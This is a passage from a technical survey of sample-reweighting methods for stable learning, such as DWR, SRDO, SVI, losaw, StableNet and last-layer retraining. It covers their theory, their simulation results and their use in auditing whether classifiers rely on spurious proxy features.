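which compares how common a row would be if the columns were independent with how common it is. The procedure resembles Zheng and Makar's permutation weighting, except that SRDO shuffles every input column and leaves the labels out.

In the example, each of the eight combinations of A, B and V makes up 12.5 percent of the second table. In the original, a combination makes up 20 percent if the flag is right and 5 percent if it is wrong, so the weights are 0.625 and 2.5. In the weighted data the flag is right half the time, and V's coefficient is zero. Weighting reduces the effective sample size of 1,000 rows to 640.

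### The minimal stable variable set

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, worked out which features these methods select. They define a stable variable set as any set S of input columns with

E[Y|S] = E[Y|X],

meaning that S predicts the average outcome as well as all the columns together. A minimal stable variable set is one from which nobody can remove a column without breaking this equation. In the example, {A, B} is minimal and {A, B, V} is stable but not minimal.

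The minimal set matters because P(Y|X) stays the same under covariate shift. If a set of columns is enough for the best possible prediction in the training data, it is also enough after any covariate shift that stays within the same range of inputs. Columns outside the minimal set can't improve that prediction, but a model of the wrong form may still use them, and their relation to the other columns can change under the shift.

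Xu and colleagues prove that there is only one minimal set of columns that is enough to predict the average outcome, provided every combination of column values has positive density. Suppose two different sets, S₁ and S₂, are each enough. Their predictions must then agree on every row. Because every combination occurs, a column that belongs only to S₁ can change while the columns in S₂ stay fixed. The prediction from S₂ doesn't change, so the prediction from S₁ can't change either. The columns that the two sets share are therefore enough by themselves, so S₁ and S₂ can't both be minimal.

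This argument fails without positive density. For example, a table might contain height, weight and body mass index, and a disease whose risk depends only on body mass index. The index alone is a minimal stable set, but so are height and weight together, because they determine the index. The data therefore cannot distinguish between the two sets.

The definition is about prediction, and the features in the minimal set are only sometimes causes of the outcome. If the outcome is a function of some columns plus noise independent of all the columns, the minimal set consists of the outcome's direct causes. If the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes X-ray findings, the set contains effects of the outcome. The definition also leaves out any feature that changes only how widely the outcome varies around its average. This makes no difference for a yes-or-no label coded 0 or 1, because its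 average is the probability of a yes.

### Why features outside the set get a coefficient of zero

Theorem 5.1 in the paper concerns a column X_i outside the minimal stable variable set. It states that any weights that make the columns independent give X_i a coefficient of zero, assuming unlimited data, exact weights and finite variances. The argument has three parts:

- Since X_i is outside the set, E[Y|X] is some function g of the other columns. The weights depend only on X, so this is still true in the weighted data.
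- In the weighted data, X_i is independent of all the other columns together. It is therefore independent of g, and its covariance with Y is zero.
- When the columns are uncorrelated, the coefficient of X_i in the regression is its covariance with Y divided by its own variance, and so it is zero.

The argument holds even if g is nonlinear. The regression can fit the outcome badly and still give the right answer about X_i, so an auditor can use a simple model to study a complicated relation. But X_i must be jointly independent of the other columns. In the example, DWR fails because V is independent of A and B each separately but not of the pair (A, B).

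The converse is weaker. Theorem 5.2 states that if X_i belongs to the minimal set, some valid weighting gives it a non-zero coefficient, but the auditor's weighting may not. For example, B is in the set, but its coefficient is zero under the SRDO weights. Half the patients have A = +1 and half have A = −1 under those weights, so a positive B raises the risk in the first half and lowers it by the same amount in the second. If the weights instead make A positive for 80 percent of patients while keeping the columns independent, the average risk for a given value of B becomes 0.62 + 0.12B, so B's coefficient is 0.12.

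Xu and colleagues also require valid weights to give every column a mean of zero. This second weighting doesn't meet that condition, but the regression here doesn't need it because it has an intercept.

Xu and colleagues call such failures very rare in their Remark 5.1. Exact cancellation probably is rare, but a coefficient can also be too small to notice. For example, body temperature may have almost no linear relation to risk if both very low and very high values are dangerous. An auditor can guard against this by trying several weightings or by adding squares and products of columns to the regression. If the regression keeps an intercept and each column by itself, the argument behind Theorem 5.1 also shows that any added term involving a column outside the set has a coefficient of zero. In the example, an added AB term has a coefficient of 0.2, which shows that B matters.

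### What changes with limited data

Theorem 5.3 bounds the squared distance between the estimated coefficients and those that exact weights and unlimited data would give. The bound has two terms, plus a remainder that becomes negligible in large samples.

One source of error is fitting the regression to a limited number of rows. This error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and it is larger when the outcome is noisy, the table has many columns, some weights are very large, or a straight line fits the outcome badly. The other source is errors in the weights. The resulting error is proportional to the weights' mean squared error, and using more rows in the regression does not remove it. In the example, if the learned weights brought the share of correct flags down to 60 percent instead of 50, V would keep a coefficient of 0.04 in a table of any size.

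Regression software that treats the weights as known will report an uncertainty that covers only the first kind of error. With enough rows, a coefficient as small as 0.04 would look highly significant even though V is outside the set. An auditor can check for this by adding a column that correlates with the real columns but that the outcome certainly doesn't depend on, such as a copy of a real column with random noise added. Its coefficient ought to be zero, so any other value gives a rough idea of how much correlation the weights failed to remove.

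DWR and SRDO differ mainly in the second term, because DWR removes only linear correlation, and its weights can be far from any that make the inputs independent. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, DWR did worse when the outcome depended on the inputs in a complicated way.

Yu, Cui and colleagues (2022) point out in *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* that perfect independence is almost impossible to reach with a finite table. They add that decorrelating the stable features from one another wastes data. For example, two legitimate measures of how ill a patient is may be strongly correlated, and decorrelating them can take extreme weights that sharply reduce the effective sample size. Their method estimates how likely each column is to be stable and gives less weight to decorrelating pairs in which both columns probably are. It also penalises the use of many columns, so that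 small leftover coefficients tend to become zero. They prove that for a suitable penalty, the chance of selecting exactly the right columns approaches 1 as the sample grows, provided that the correlations between stable and unstable columns are weak enough. The drawback for an audit is that the outcome now helps to determine the weights.

Another remedy is to average several weightings that satisfy the same conditions. In *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) show that a strict form of DWR has infinitely many solutions, if it has any, once a table with p columns has more than p(p+1)/2 + 1 rows. For twelve columns, that threshold is 79 rows. They run the algorithm from several random starting points and average the resulting weights, which gives another valid solution. Averaging reduces error that varies between runs but not error that every run shares,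 such as DWR's error with the flag.

### Auditing the label and auditing the model

When the outcome is the true label Y, the regression shows which features help predict Y in these data, given the others. It doesn't involve the classifier under audit, which may use features outside the minimal set and may not use every feature in it.

An auditor can study the classifier by using its output f(X), such as its score for disease, as the outcome instead. Xu and colleagues don't propose this, but it follows from Theorem 5.1. If f ignores X_i, then f(X) depends only on the other columns. Weights that make X_i independent of those columns also make it independent of f(X), so the coefficient on X_i is zero. With exact weights and unlimited data, a non-zero coefficient therefore means that f relies on X_i, in the sense that some two rows differ only in X_i and get different outputs. Such rows exist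 because every combination of values occurs.

The inference needs no assumption about P(Y|X) because it doesn't involve Y. It holds because f is a fixed function of its full input. The auditor also doesn't need labels, so could run the test on recent deployment cases that nobody has diagnosed yet. The outcome noise in Theorem 5.3 also disappears, but the errors from a poor linear fit and imperfect weights remain.

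Suppose a hospital has put the ordinary regression from the example into service, so that f(X) = 0.5 + 0.2A + 0.12V. With unlimited data and the SRDO weights, the coefficients are as follows:

| Input | Label Y, no weights | Label Y, weighted | Model output f(X), weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V (the flag) | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |

The last two columns differ for V. The model relies on this flag, but the weighted data show no sign that the disease depends on it once A and B are known. B has a zero in both columns. The model doesn't use B, but the disease does depend on it, in a way that this weighting hides. With f(X) as the outcome, the weighting could also hide the model's dependence on B if the model contained an AB term, so a zero in either audit doesn't prove that the outcome doesn't depend on the feature.

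Analysing a model's outputs without breaking the correlations between its inputs can point to features the model never uses. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on data from 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They explained its predictions with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. A version that preserves the correlations between inputs gave body mass index some of the credit, while a version that breaks them gave it none.

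Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the question. In a simulation with loan data, applicants lowered their predicted risk of default much faster by changing the features ranked highest by the version that breaks correlations, because the model used those features. The version that keeps correlations was better at finding which of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, where the goal was to understand the biology rather than the model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) draws the same distinction. An audit for reliance is about the model, so it should break the correlations.

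Chen and colleagues note that the second version evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that could not exist. Weighting avoids this because it uses only real rows. But when a combination is rare, the few rows that have it get very large weights. If the auditor can query the model, changing one input at a time is a more direct test of reliance. The weighted regression is most useful when the auditor has only a record of past inputs and outputs.

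*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) works under that restriction but doesn't use decorrelation weights. It trains one transparent model to imitate a risk score and another of the same type to predict the true outcome, then compares how the two models use the features. One test case was a Chicago Police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The data had 16 features, and the police said the score used eight of them. The imitation model gave no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex, while the outcome model used them.

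This agrees with what the police said and shows that the two audits can produce different results for the same feature. But without weights, the method depends on the transparent model being flexible enough to imitate the score. If it isn't, a correlated feature can stand in for whatever the model is missing, as V does for AB.

A model that doesn't use race directly can still treat racial groups differently through inputs that correlate with it. Tan and colleagues warn that leaving race out of a model can make such bias harder to detect. A zero coefficient for race in an audit of f(X) therefore doesn't rule out indirect effects.

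### Where the guarantees end

The audit of Y applies to deployment only under covariate shift, when P(Y|X) stays the same, because the minimal stable variable set is stable only under that condition. Suppose a table held the lung signs and the hospital token for each chest X-ray that Zech and colleagues studied. The token would belong to the minimal stable variable set, so the audit would find that the task supports it, even though the token's association with pneumonia can break in deployment.

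The audit of f(X) doesn't have this problem, because the model stays the same whatever happens to patients. But it shows only that the model relies on a feature. Whether that reliance is spurious depends on how P(Y|X) will behave in deployment, which we can't learn from either regression.

Both audits need the strictest form of overlap, in which every combination of input values has positive density. Many tables violate this assumption, which Xu and colleagues defend as reasonable on the grounds that data always contain some uncertainty. The violations come from columns calculated from other columns, such as body mass index, and from codes that only one department uses. An auditor can drop a calculated column or treat related columns as a single group, but a grouped result doesn't apply to the individual columns. Even without such columns, a table with many inputs usually leaves most combinations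 empty. SRDO still produces weights for such a table, because its classifier estimates how common the missing combinations are without any data on them.

Xu and colleagues cover regression and binary labels, and leave multiclass classification to future work. An auditor could treat each class as a separate binary label, or each class score as a separate output. For regression, the theory also assumes the aim is to predict the average. A model trained to minimise absolute error instead predicts the median, which may depend on different features.

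Computation could also limit some related methods, which look for relations that hold across several environments. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, construct cases in which an exhaustive search would find such a relation from a moderate amount of data but no fast algorithm can, if a related problem is as hard as they assume. The result does not cover decorrelation weights.

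The auditor also has to see the model's whole input. An image classifier takes in every pixel, and nobody can make all the pixels independent. A natural alternative is to extract a few named concepts from each film, such as opacity, token and patient position, and decorrelate those. But the output then depends on the concepts C and on everything else in the image, U. Averaged over films with the same concepts, it is

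E[f(X)|C] = E[h(C,U)|C],

where h is the classifier written as a function of C and U. This average can vary with the token even if h ignores the token, because films with different tokens may also differ in contrast or sharpness. A non-zero coefficient for the token no longer proves reliance on it. Versions of the method for deep networks decorrelate internal features instead of pixels, so a result about one of those features is not yet a result about anything visible in the film.

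Tables can also lack features that a model uses. Tan and colleagues also audited COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, using data that journalists obtained through a public records request. None of their models could imitate the score to within two points on its ten-point scale. To check for missing inputs, they compared the errors of the imitation with those of the outcome model. If the score uses an unrecorded feature that also predicts reoffending, both models lack it and their errors should be positively correlated. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores they audited.

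A correlation near zero is only partial evidence that the score used no unrecorded features. If the score used one that had nothing to do with reoffending, the imitation would get worse but the outcome model would not, so the test would miss it.

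## Simulations: how well decorrelation works on finite data

In a simulation, the researcher writes the rule that generates the outcome, and so knows which features matter. The researcher can then count how often a method finds those features with imperfect weights and a limited number of rows.

Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, give a small example in which a standard method gets the answer wrong. The table has five features, and the outcome is

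Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise.

The features and the noise all have a variance of 1. The correlation between X₁ and X₂ is 0.5, and every other pair of features has a correlation of 0.8. Only X₁ and X₂ affect Y; the last three features do not. Fröhlich and colleagues fitted random forests to 1,000 rows at a time and averaged the importance scores over 1,000 repetitions. The last three features scored higher than X₁ and X₂.

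A random forest averages many decision trees, and each tree splits the rows on one feature at a time. At every step it takes the split that most reduces the variance of Y within the resulting groups, and a feature's importance is the total reduction from its splits. At the first split, what counts is how strongly each feature varies with Y by itself:

Cov(X₁, Y) = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5

Cov(X₃, Y) = 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

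The noise feature ranks highest because it is strongly correlated with both signal features, while X₁ and X₂ are only weakly correlated with each other. If X₁ and X₂ also had a correlation of 0.8, each would have a covariance of 1.8 with Y. In that version, the signal features ranked highest.

Ordinary accuracy barely reveals the problem, because a linear model that used only the three noise features would explain 73.8 percent of the variance in Y, compared with 75 percent for one that used X₁ and X₂.

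The scores correctly show that the forest relies on the noise features, since it splits on them. They are misleading only when read as evidence of which features determine Y.

### Decorrelating one feature at a time

The remedy that Fröhlich and colleagues propose is local sample weighting, or losaw. DWR and SRDO look for one set of weights that decorrelates all the columns. Losaw takes a single target feature X_p and weights the rows so that it is independent of the others, which may stay correlated among themselves. The weight of a row x is

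w(x) = P(x_p) / P(x_p | the other features).

This is inverse-propensity weighting from causal inference, with the target feature as the treatment and the other features as the confounders. To estimate the denominator of the fraction, the analyst fits a model that predicts the target feature from the others. The argument behind Theorem 5.1 requires only that the target feature be independent of the others, so this weighting is sufficient. However, the analyst must compute a new set of weights for each feature tested.

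Correlation can also hide a feature that matters. In another of their examples, two features take the values 0 and 1 and agree in 80 percent of rows, and the outcome is 5X₁ − 3X₂. The average outcome is 1 whether X₂ is 0 or 1, so X₂ looks irrelevant. After weighting, the averages are 2.5 and −0.5, and the difference between them is the true effect of X₂, −3.

The weights can become extreme. Suppose the features are normally distributed, and let R be the correlation between the target and the best linear prediction of it from the other features. With exact weights, the effective sample size as a share of the rows is

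√(1 − 4R²) / (1 − R²).

The share is 88 percent at R = 0.3, 71 percent at R = 0.4, and zero at R = 0.5. When R is 0.5 or higher, the weights have infinite variance, and a few rows dominate the result however long the table is. In the five-feature example, R is above 0.8 for every feature, so exact weights would be useless.

Losaw therefore sets a minimum, η, for the effective sample size as a share of the rows. If the effective sample size falls below this minimum, the algorithm caps the largest weights and spreads the excess evenly over the other rows until the minimum is met. With η = 1, all rows count equally, so the weighting has no effect. Lowering η removes more of the correlation but leaves less information.

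In a forest, the algorithm recomputes these weights for each candidate feature at every split. Fröhlich and colleagues compared such forests with ordinary ones on seven outcome rules, with 250 simulated datasets for each setting and η = 0.25. The table shows the results for Y = X₁ + X₂ plus a little noise, in data with 100 features. The signal features had a correlation of 0.4 with each other and 0.8 with a shared noise feature. The ranking score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every signal feature ranks above every noise feature. R² is the share of variance the forest explains in new data where all the features are independent.

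| Features | Rows | Ranking score, ordinary forest | Ranking score, weighted forest | R², ordinary forest | R², weighted forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 500 | 0.417 | 0.547 | 0.315 | 0.516 |
| Normal | 5,000 | 0.417 | 0.656 | 0.445 | 0.668 |
| Three-valued | 500 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.265 | 0.358 |
| Three-valued | 5,000 | 0.417 | 0.999 | 0.600 | 0.787 |

The repeated 0.417 results when a noise feature ranks first and the two signal features rank second and third, if straight lines join the points of the curve. The ordinary forest apparently made this mistake in nearly every dataset, and ten times as many rows did not help. Weighting fixed the ranking almost completely for three-valued features with 5,000 rows but did nothing for them with 500. It helped only partly with normal features, probably because normal features this strongly correlated need weights that the floor doesn't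 allow.

The R² values confirm that the forests relied on noise features. With 5,000 rows of normal features, the ordinary forest explained 88.5 percent of the variance in new data that kept the original correlations, but 44.5 percent when the features were independent. The weighted forest dropped from 88.8 to 66.8 percent.

When each group of correlated features contained at most one signal feature, both kinds of forest ranked the features almost perfectly. An auditor therefore has most reason to distrust ordinary importance scores when a suspected proxy correlates with several legitimate features.

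The gains for neural networks were much smaller. At each training step, the algorithm picks a feature with probability proportional to its current importance in the network, then draws the next batch of rows using that feature's weights. With 1,000 features, of which seven mattered, ordinary training already reached ranking scores between 0.970 and 1.000, and weighting raised the lowest score to 0.983. The gap between the least important signal feature and the most important noise feature widened by 0.02 for two outcome rules and by 0.055 for the third. For the first two rules, the weighted network did slightly worse on data with independent features, in one case with an R² of 0.068 instead of 0.106. Fröhlich and colleagues did not tune either network, which may explain part of this.

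They also varied the floor η from 0.01 to 0.80 in a forest with ten features. Lowering it improved the ranking considerably but slightly reduced accuracy on data like the training data. A high floor moves the result closer to the unweighted one, as milder group weights do, so an auditor should report results for several floors. If a proxy looks important at η = 0.8 but less so as η falls, it probably looked important because it was correlated with other features.

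### Recovering the stable features

Xu and colleagues tested whether DWR and SRDO find the minimal stable variable set. Their simulated data had five stable features (S₁ to S₅), which determined the outcome, and five others (V₁ to V₅), which did not. The outcome was a linear function f of the stable features plus a nonlinear term, either S₁S₂S₃/4 or a small random neural network.

They created the spurious correlation by discarding rows. Each row stayed in the data with a probability of

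|r|^(−10·D₄) × |r|^(−10·D₅),

where D₄ is the distance between V₄ and f(S), the outcome without its noise, and D₅ is the same for V₅. Rows in which V₄ and V₅ happened to lie close to f(S) were more likely to survive, so in the surviving rows the two features predicted the outcome. The bias rate r sets the strength. For a distance of 0.1, each factor is 67 percent at r = 1.5 and 33 percent at r = 3. A negative r reverses the sign of the correlation.

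Xu and colleagues trained on 10,000 rows at seven strengths of spurious correlation, with r between 1.5 and 3.0. Each method scored the ten features, and a small neural network then learned to predict the outcome from the top five. They tested this network in ten environments with r from −3 to 3, so the spurious correlation was reversed in half of them. They also tested eight ordinary feature selection methods for comparison, including plain correlation, lasso regression and random forests.

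DWR and SRDO found the stable features more reliably than the other eight methods, and networks trained on the features they selected had the lowest and steadiest errors. All the methods tended to get worse as the training correlation grew. SRDO did better than DWR in most settings. DWR worked well with the product term, but failed to find the right set of features when the nonlinear term was a neural network and the correlation was strong. The five stable features come first in all eight rankings that Xu and colleagues report for SRDO, which cover four correlation strengths and both kinds of outcome.

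These results show how well the methods rank features, which is easier than what an audit requires. Every method selected five features because the researchers knew that five were stable. An auditor doesn't know the number and has to decide whether a particular coefficient is really zero. Ranking doesn't settle that, because a method can rank V₄ sixth and still give it a coefficient well away from zero.

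### Why decorrelating everything is expensive

The stable features in that experiment were only weakly correlated, and 10,000 rows is plenty for ten columns. In 2022, Yu and colleagues tested a harder case, with correlations of 0.9 among the stable features. Two such columns rarely differ much, so weights that decorrelate them have to concentrate on the few rows where they do. In the study's smaller samples, DWR's effective sample size fell to as little as a tenth of the number of rows.

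Decorrelation increased the average error when data were limited. With 1,000 rows and a bias rate of 2.5, the average error across the test environments was 0.435 for ordinary least squares, 0.586 for DWR, and 0.601 for SRDO. DWR's error varied about half as much across environments as that of least squares, but its worst error was higher (0.676 compared with 0.572). With 2,000 rows, the three methods had nearly the same average error.

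Decorrelating columns that are irrelevant to the question also shrinks the effective sample size. Suppose a table of 1,000 rows has ten normally distributed columns in five separate pairs, each pair with a correlation of 0.4. By the formula above, decorrelating one pair leaves an effective sample size of 714. Decorrelating all five compounds the loss and leaves 186, which roughly doubles the standard errors. If the auditor wants to know about one column, and the other four pairs are irrelevant to the model, decorrelating those pairs adds uncertainty with no benefit.

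Losaw avoids much of this waste by adjusting only for features that matter. In the forest simulations, Fröhlich and colleagues adjusted for at most ten features, chosen for their importance in a preliminary forest and their correlation with the target. This shortcut is safe only if the preliminary model finds the features that matter, and the five-feature example shows how a forest can rank them in the wrong order.

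### Sparse decorrelation and averaged weights

Sparse variable independence (SVI), a 2022 method by Yu and colleagues, alternates between weighting the rows and estimating the probability μ that each column is stable. In the next round, it chooses weights to reduce the sum of squared covariances between columns, after multiplying the covariance of columns i and j by 1 − μ_iμ_j. If both columns are 90 percent likely to be stable, this factor is 0.19, so SVI does little to reduce their correlation. If one is 90 percent likely to be stable and the other 10 percent, the factor is 0.91.

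With 1,000 rows, SVI's average error was 0.356, compared with 0.435 for least squares. A single round, before the algorithm exempts any pair of columns from decorrelation, already reduced the error to 0.374. That round selects columns using ordinary DWR weights, then fits an unweighted regression to them. Selecting columns without weights gave a higher error, 0.498. So DWR weights can be good enough for selecting columns even when they are too noisy for the final regression.

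SVI reduced error even more when a neural network generated the outcome. With 25,000 rows and a bias rate of 2.2, the average error was 0.498 for an unweighted network, 0.469 for SRDO and 0.126 for the nonlinear version of SVI.

In 2025, Yu and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy, averaging the weights from multiple runs. They used ten runs because more brought little further benefit. The next table gives the total absolute error in the regression coefficients, again with correlations of 0.9 among the stable features but with a bias rate of 2.1.

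| Method | 1,000 rows | 2,000 rows | 15,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.895 | 0.815 | 0.765 |
| DWR | 1.432 | 0.693 | 0.614 |
| DWR, averaged weights | 1.308 | 0.667 | 0.557 |
| SRDO | 0.781 | 0.961 | 0.644 |
| SRDO, averaged weights | 0.702 | 0.822 | 0.577 |

Least squares hardly improves with fifteen times as many rows, because most of its error is bias from the correlated features. DWR's error falls by more than half over the same range, as expected if most of it comes from variance. Averaging lowers the error by 4 to 14 percent in every column, a modest gain compared with the gain from more data.

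Prediction error followed a similar pattern. At 1,000 rows, averaging the weights cut DWR's error in the test environments from 0.600 to 0.507, but least squares had an error of 0.393. DWR with averaged weights was slightly better than least squares only at 15,000 rows, with an error of 0.375 against 0.382.

SVI relies on the unstable features being only weakly correlated with one another, and it can do worse than least squares when they are strongly correlated. When Yu and colleagues set the correlations to 0.7 within both groups and used 1,000 rows and a bias rate of 2.5, SVI's error was 0.706, compared with 0.602 for least squares. Averaging the weights reduced SVI's error to 0.653. SRDO was the best of the weighting methods, with an error of 0.488 before averaging and 0.465 after. With 2,000 rows, SVI's error fell to 0.458, while that of least squares stayed at 0.602.

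No method performs best in every simulation. The ranking depends on correlations among stable and unstable features, and an auditor can't tell beforehand which features are which. With about a thousand rows and strongly correlated columns, a non-zero coefficient after global decorrelation is weak evidence for any conclusion. Agreement between several methods would be more persuasive, though the methods may make the same errors.

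### What the generators take for granted

All of these simulations satisfy the assumptions that the methods need. The table contains every feature that affects the outcome, every combination of feature values is possible, the noise is independent of the features, and the shifts leave P(Y|X) unchanged. Good results therefore show that the algorithms can work on finite data when the theory applies, but not how often it applies.

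Xu and colleagues discard rows according to the distance between V and f(S), which is a function of the inputs alone. If they used the distance between V and the actual outcome Y instead, V would carry information about the noise in Y and would help to predict Y even when all the stable features were known. P(Y|X) would then differ between environments, and decorrelation would give V a non-zero coefficient, which would be correct for the training data but misleading for deployment.

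The same thing can happen in a hospital archive. Suppose staff keep every record in which a clerk's flag matches the final diagnosis, but only half of the rest. Among patients whose other results put their risk at 50 percent, the archive will show a risk of 67 percent for those with a positive flag and 33 percent for those with a negative one. At a hospital that keeps all its records, the risk is 50 percent for both.

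The simulations also do not test the audit of a finished model. They all have a numerical outcome rather than a class label, and their goal is to find the features that determine the outcome, not those an existing classifier uses.

An auditor can fill part of this gap with a simulation based on the real inputs. The auditor first builds a model that ignores the suspected proxy but otherwise resembles the audited one, for instance by training it without that column. They then run the weighted regression on its outputs. Any nonzero coefficient on the proxy is an error of the method, whether it comes from poor weights, too few rows or missing combinations of values. Repeating this with models that rely increasingly on the proxy shows the weakest reliance the audit could detect in that table.

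## Experiments on image classifiers

An image has no columns to decorrelate, and nobody knows the exact rule that links its pixels to its label. Researchers therefore vary how strongly a proxy correlates with the label in the training images, or how well a network can represent the proxy, and observe the network's errors. Some early work applies decorrelation weights to the features inside a network.

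### Decorrelating a network's internal features

In *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021) introduced StableNet, which weights training images so that the features in a network's internal representation become independent of one another. Their example is a set of dog pictures in which most of the dogs are in water. Dog and water features then occur together, and an ordinary network uses both. If the weights make these features independent, water no longer helps the network predict the label during training.

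Covariance alone can miss a dependence. Suppose a feature A takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and B is its square. B depends entirely on A, yet their covariance is zero. StableNet first passes each feature through random functions of the form

√2 cos(ωx + φ),

drawing ω from a normal distribution and φ evenly from 0 to 2π, and then computes the covariances of the results. These functions are known as random Fourier features. In the example, cos(A) equals cos(B) in every case, so their covariance is not zero and the dependence shows.

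StableNet alternates between training the network on the weighted images and adjusting the image weights to shrink the sum of squared covariances over all pairs of features. Weighting a whole dataset at once would take too much memory, so StableNet learns weights only for the current batch of images and combines them with saved features and weights from earlier batches. A layer with 512 features has 130,816 pairs, and with so few images the weights can probably reduce the dependence between features but not remove it.

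StableNet also works only on pairs of features. In the earlier example, the clerk's flag is independent of each test result taken alone, so StableNet would leave every weight at 1, as DWR does. It would do better only if the network had learned a separate feature for whether the two results match.

Zhang and colleagues tested StableNet in four settings. In the hardest setting, dogs are usually on grass and cats on sofas in the training images, and the other way round in the test images. They report that StableNet compared well with leading methods on four image benchmarks. If a network trained with StableNet's sample weights outperforms an ordinary one when the backgrounds switch, the ordinary network probably relied on the backgrounds. But the comparison doesn't show which internal feature represents them. The theorems for linear regression also don't apply, because the features change during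 training and are partly shaped by the labels.

StableNet decorrelates all features, including legitimate ones. Yu and colleagues later showed, in simulations published in 2022 and 2025, how much data this can waste. Their methods, sparse decorrelation and averaged weights, partly remedy the problem.

### Retraining only the last layer

Changing only a network's last layer may be enough. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, kept an ordinary network's features and replaced its last layer. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), trains the new layer on a small set of images in which all groups are the same size, so the proxy no longer predicts the label.

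The main test of deep feature reweighting (DFR) used Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds in which photographs of birds are pasted onto pictures of land or water. Only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. DFR raised worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird type and background, from an ordinary network's 74.9 percent to 92.9 percent. Average accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent, because the background helps classify pictures like those in the training set.

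In a related experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on several versions of the dataset and tested each one on pictures of birds with ordinary backgrounds and on pictures of the same kind of birds against plain grey. The table gives the worst-group accuracies.

| Training pictures | Ordinary test backgrounds | Grey test backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background independent of bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
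| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The second and third networks recognised birds almost as well as the first once the background was removed. Even the network trained without any pictures of birds against the wrong background had learned what the birds look like. Reweighting the training pictures could not have shown this, because two of the four groups were empty.

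The last row suggests that low worst-group accuracy does not always mean a network relies on backgrounds. The network trained on grey backgrounds did about as badly on ordinary pictures as the one trained with the 95 percent match, although its Waterbirds training contained no association between birds and backgrounds. Unfamiliar clutter in the pictures may have lowered its accuracy instead.

In the notation of the first section, DFR keeps the features h and retrains only the last layer's weights w. No w could recover the bird from features that didn't contain it, so high accuracy after retraining means the original network already encoded the core feature. Its last layer gave that feature too little weight compared with the background. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the scores for a Waterbirds picture are roughly the sum of those for the bird alone and the background alone, which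 fits this account.

In another experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture, the core feature, in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label in training, networks had a worst-group accuracy of zero. A new classifier trained on the same internal features could still recover the core feature when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably when it was a photograph of a car or truck.

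This experiment also shows why removing a proxy can be a poor test. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network may treat a blacked-out top half as a 1 rather than as neutral.

An auditor who uses DFR as a test needs a control, since a new last layer may differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to the proxy. Kirichenko and colleagues included one in an experiment with nine broad ImageNet classes. They trained one last layer on the original pictures and others on data that included objects against random backgrounds, all with the same underlying features. The first layer was 86 percent accurate on pictures with random backgrounds, and the others were significantly more accurate.

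Retraining the last layer with DFR only partly reduces a network's reliance on texture. When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, a standard ImageNet network classifies it by shape 21.4 percent of the time. DFR raised this to 34 percent, while training the entire network on images without the original textures raised it to 81.4 percent.

Several groups have built on DFR. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) found that features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from specialised methods. Qiu and colleagues (2023) removed the need for a balanced set by giving more weight to held-out cases that the network gets wrong. Last-layer retraining is one of the six mitigation strategies in the ShortKit-ML software that Cajas and colleagues released in 2026.

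### Shortcut testing

DFR shows that a network encodes the core feature. In 2023, Brown and colleagues studied the proxy instead. They varied how strongly a network encodes it and measured the effect on fairness. Their main experiment concerns age and effusion (fluid around the lungs) in the NIH chest X-rays.

The network has shared layers that turn a film into features, and two separate parts, called heads, one of which uses the features to predict effusion and the other to predict age. During training, each head sends corrections back to the shared layers, and the researchers multiplied those from the age head by a scaling factor. A positive factor pushes the shared layers to encode age more strongly, a negative one pushes them to discard information about age, and zero gives an ordinary effusion classifier. For each of 25 factors, the researchers trained five networks with different random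 seeds, 125 in total.

They then made three measurements on every network:

1. Performance is the AUC for effusion. They excluded networks with an AUC below 0.8.
2. Age encoding is the error of a linear probe that predicts age from the frozen features, in years.
3. Unfairness is a quantity called separation, which measures how the network's error rates change with age.

Separation is the average steepness, ignoring sign, of two logistic curves that relate age to the chance that the network predicts effusion. One curve is fitted to patients with effusion and the other to patients without it. A value of 0.01 corresponds to a change of about 10.5 percent in the odds of a positive prediction per decade of life. The measure can miss a network that does badly on both the youngest and the oldest patients, because it captures only trends that run in one direction.

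Probes on ordinary effusion classifiers predicted age with an error of 11.9 years. Guessing the average age for everyone gives an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained directly to predict age has an error of 6.4 years. The effusion classifiers therefore encoded some information about age, although no one trained them to.

Brown and colleagues ran the whole procedure on three versions of the training data. For the biased version, they preferentially dropped older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. For the balanced version, they dropped patients until the two groups had roughly the same ages. The last two columns show the rank correlation between the age probe's error and separation.

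| Training data | Age gap, effusion minus no effusion | Average AUC | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.668 | less than 0.001 |
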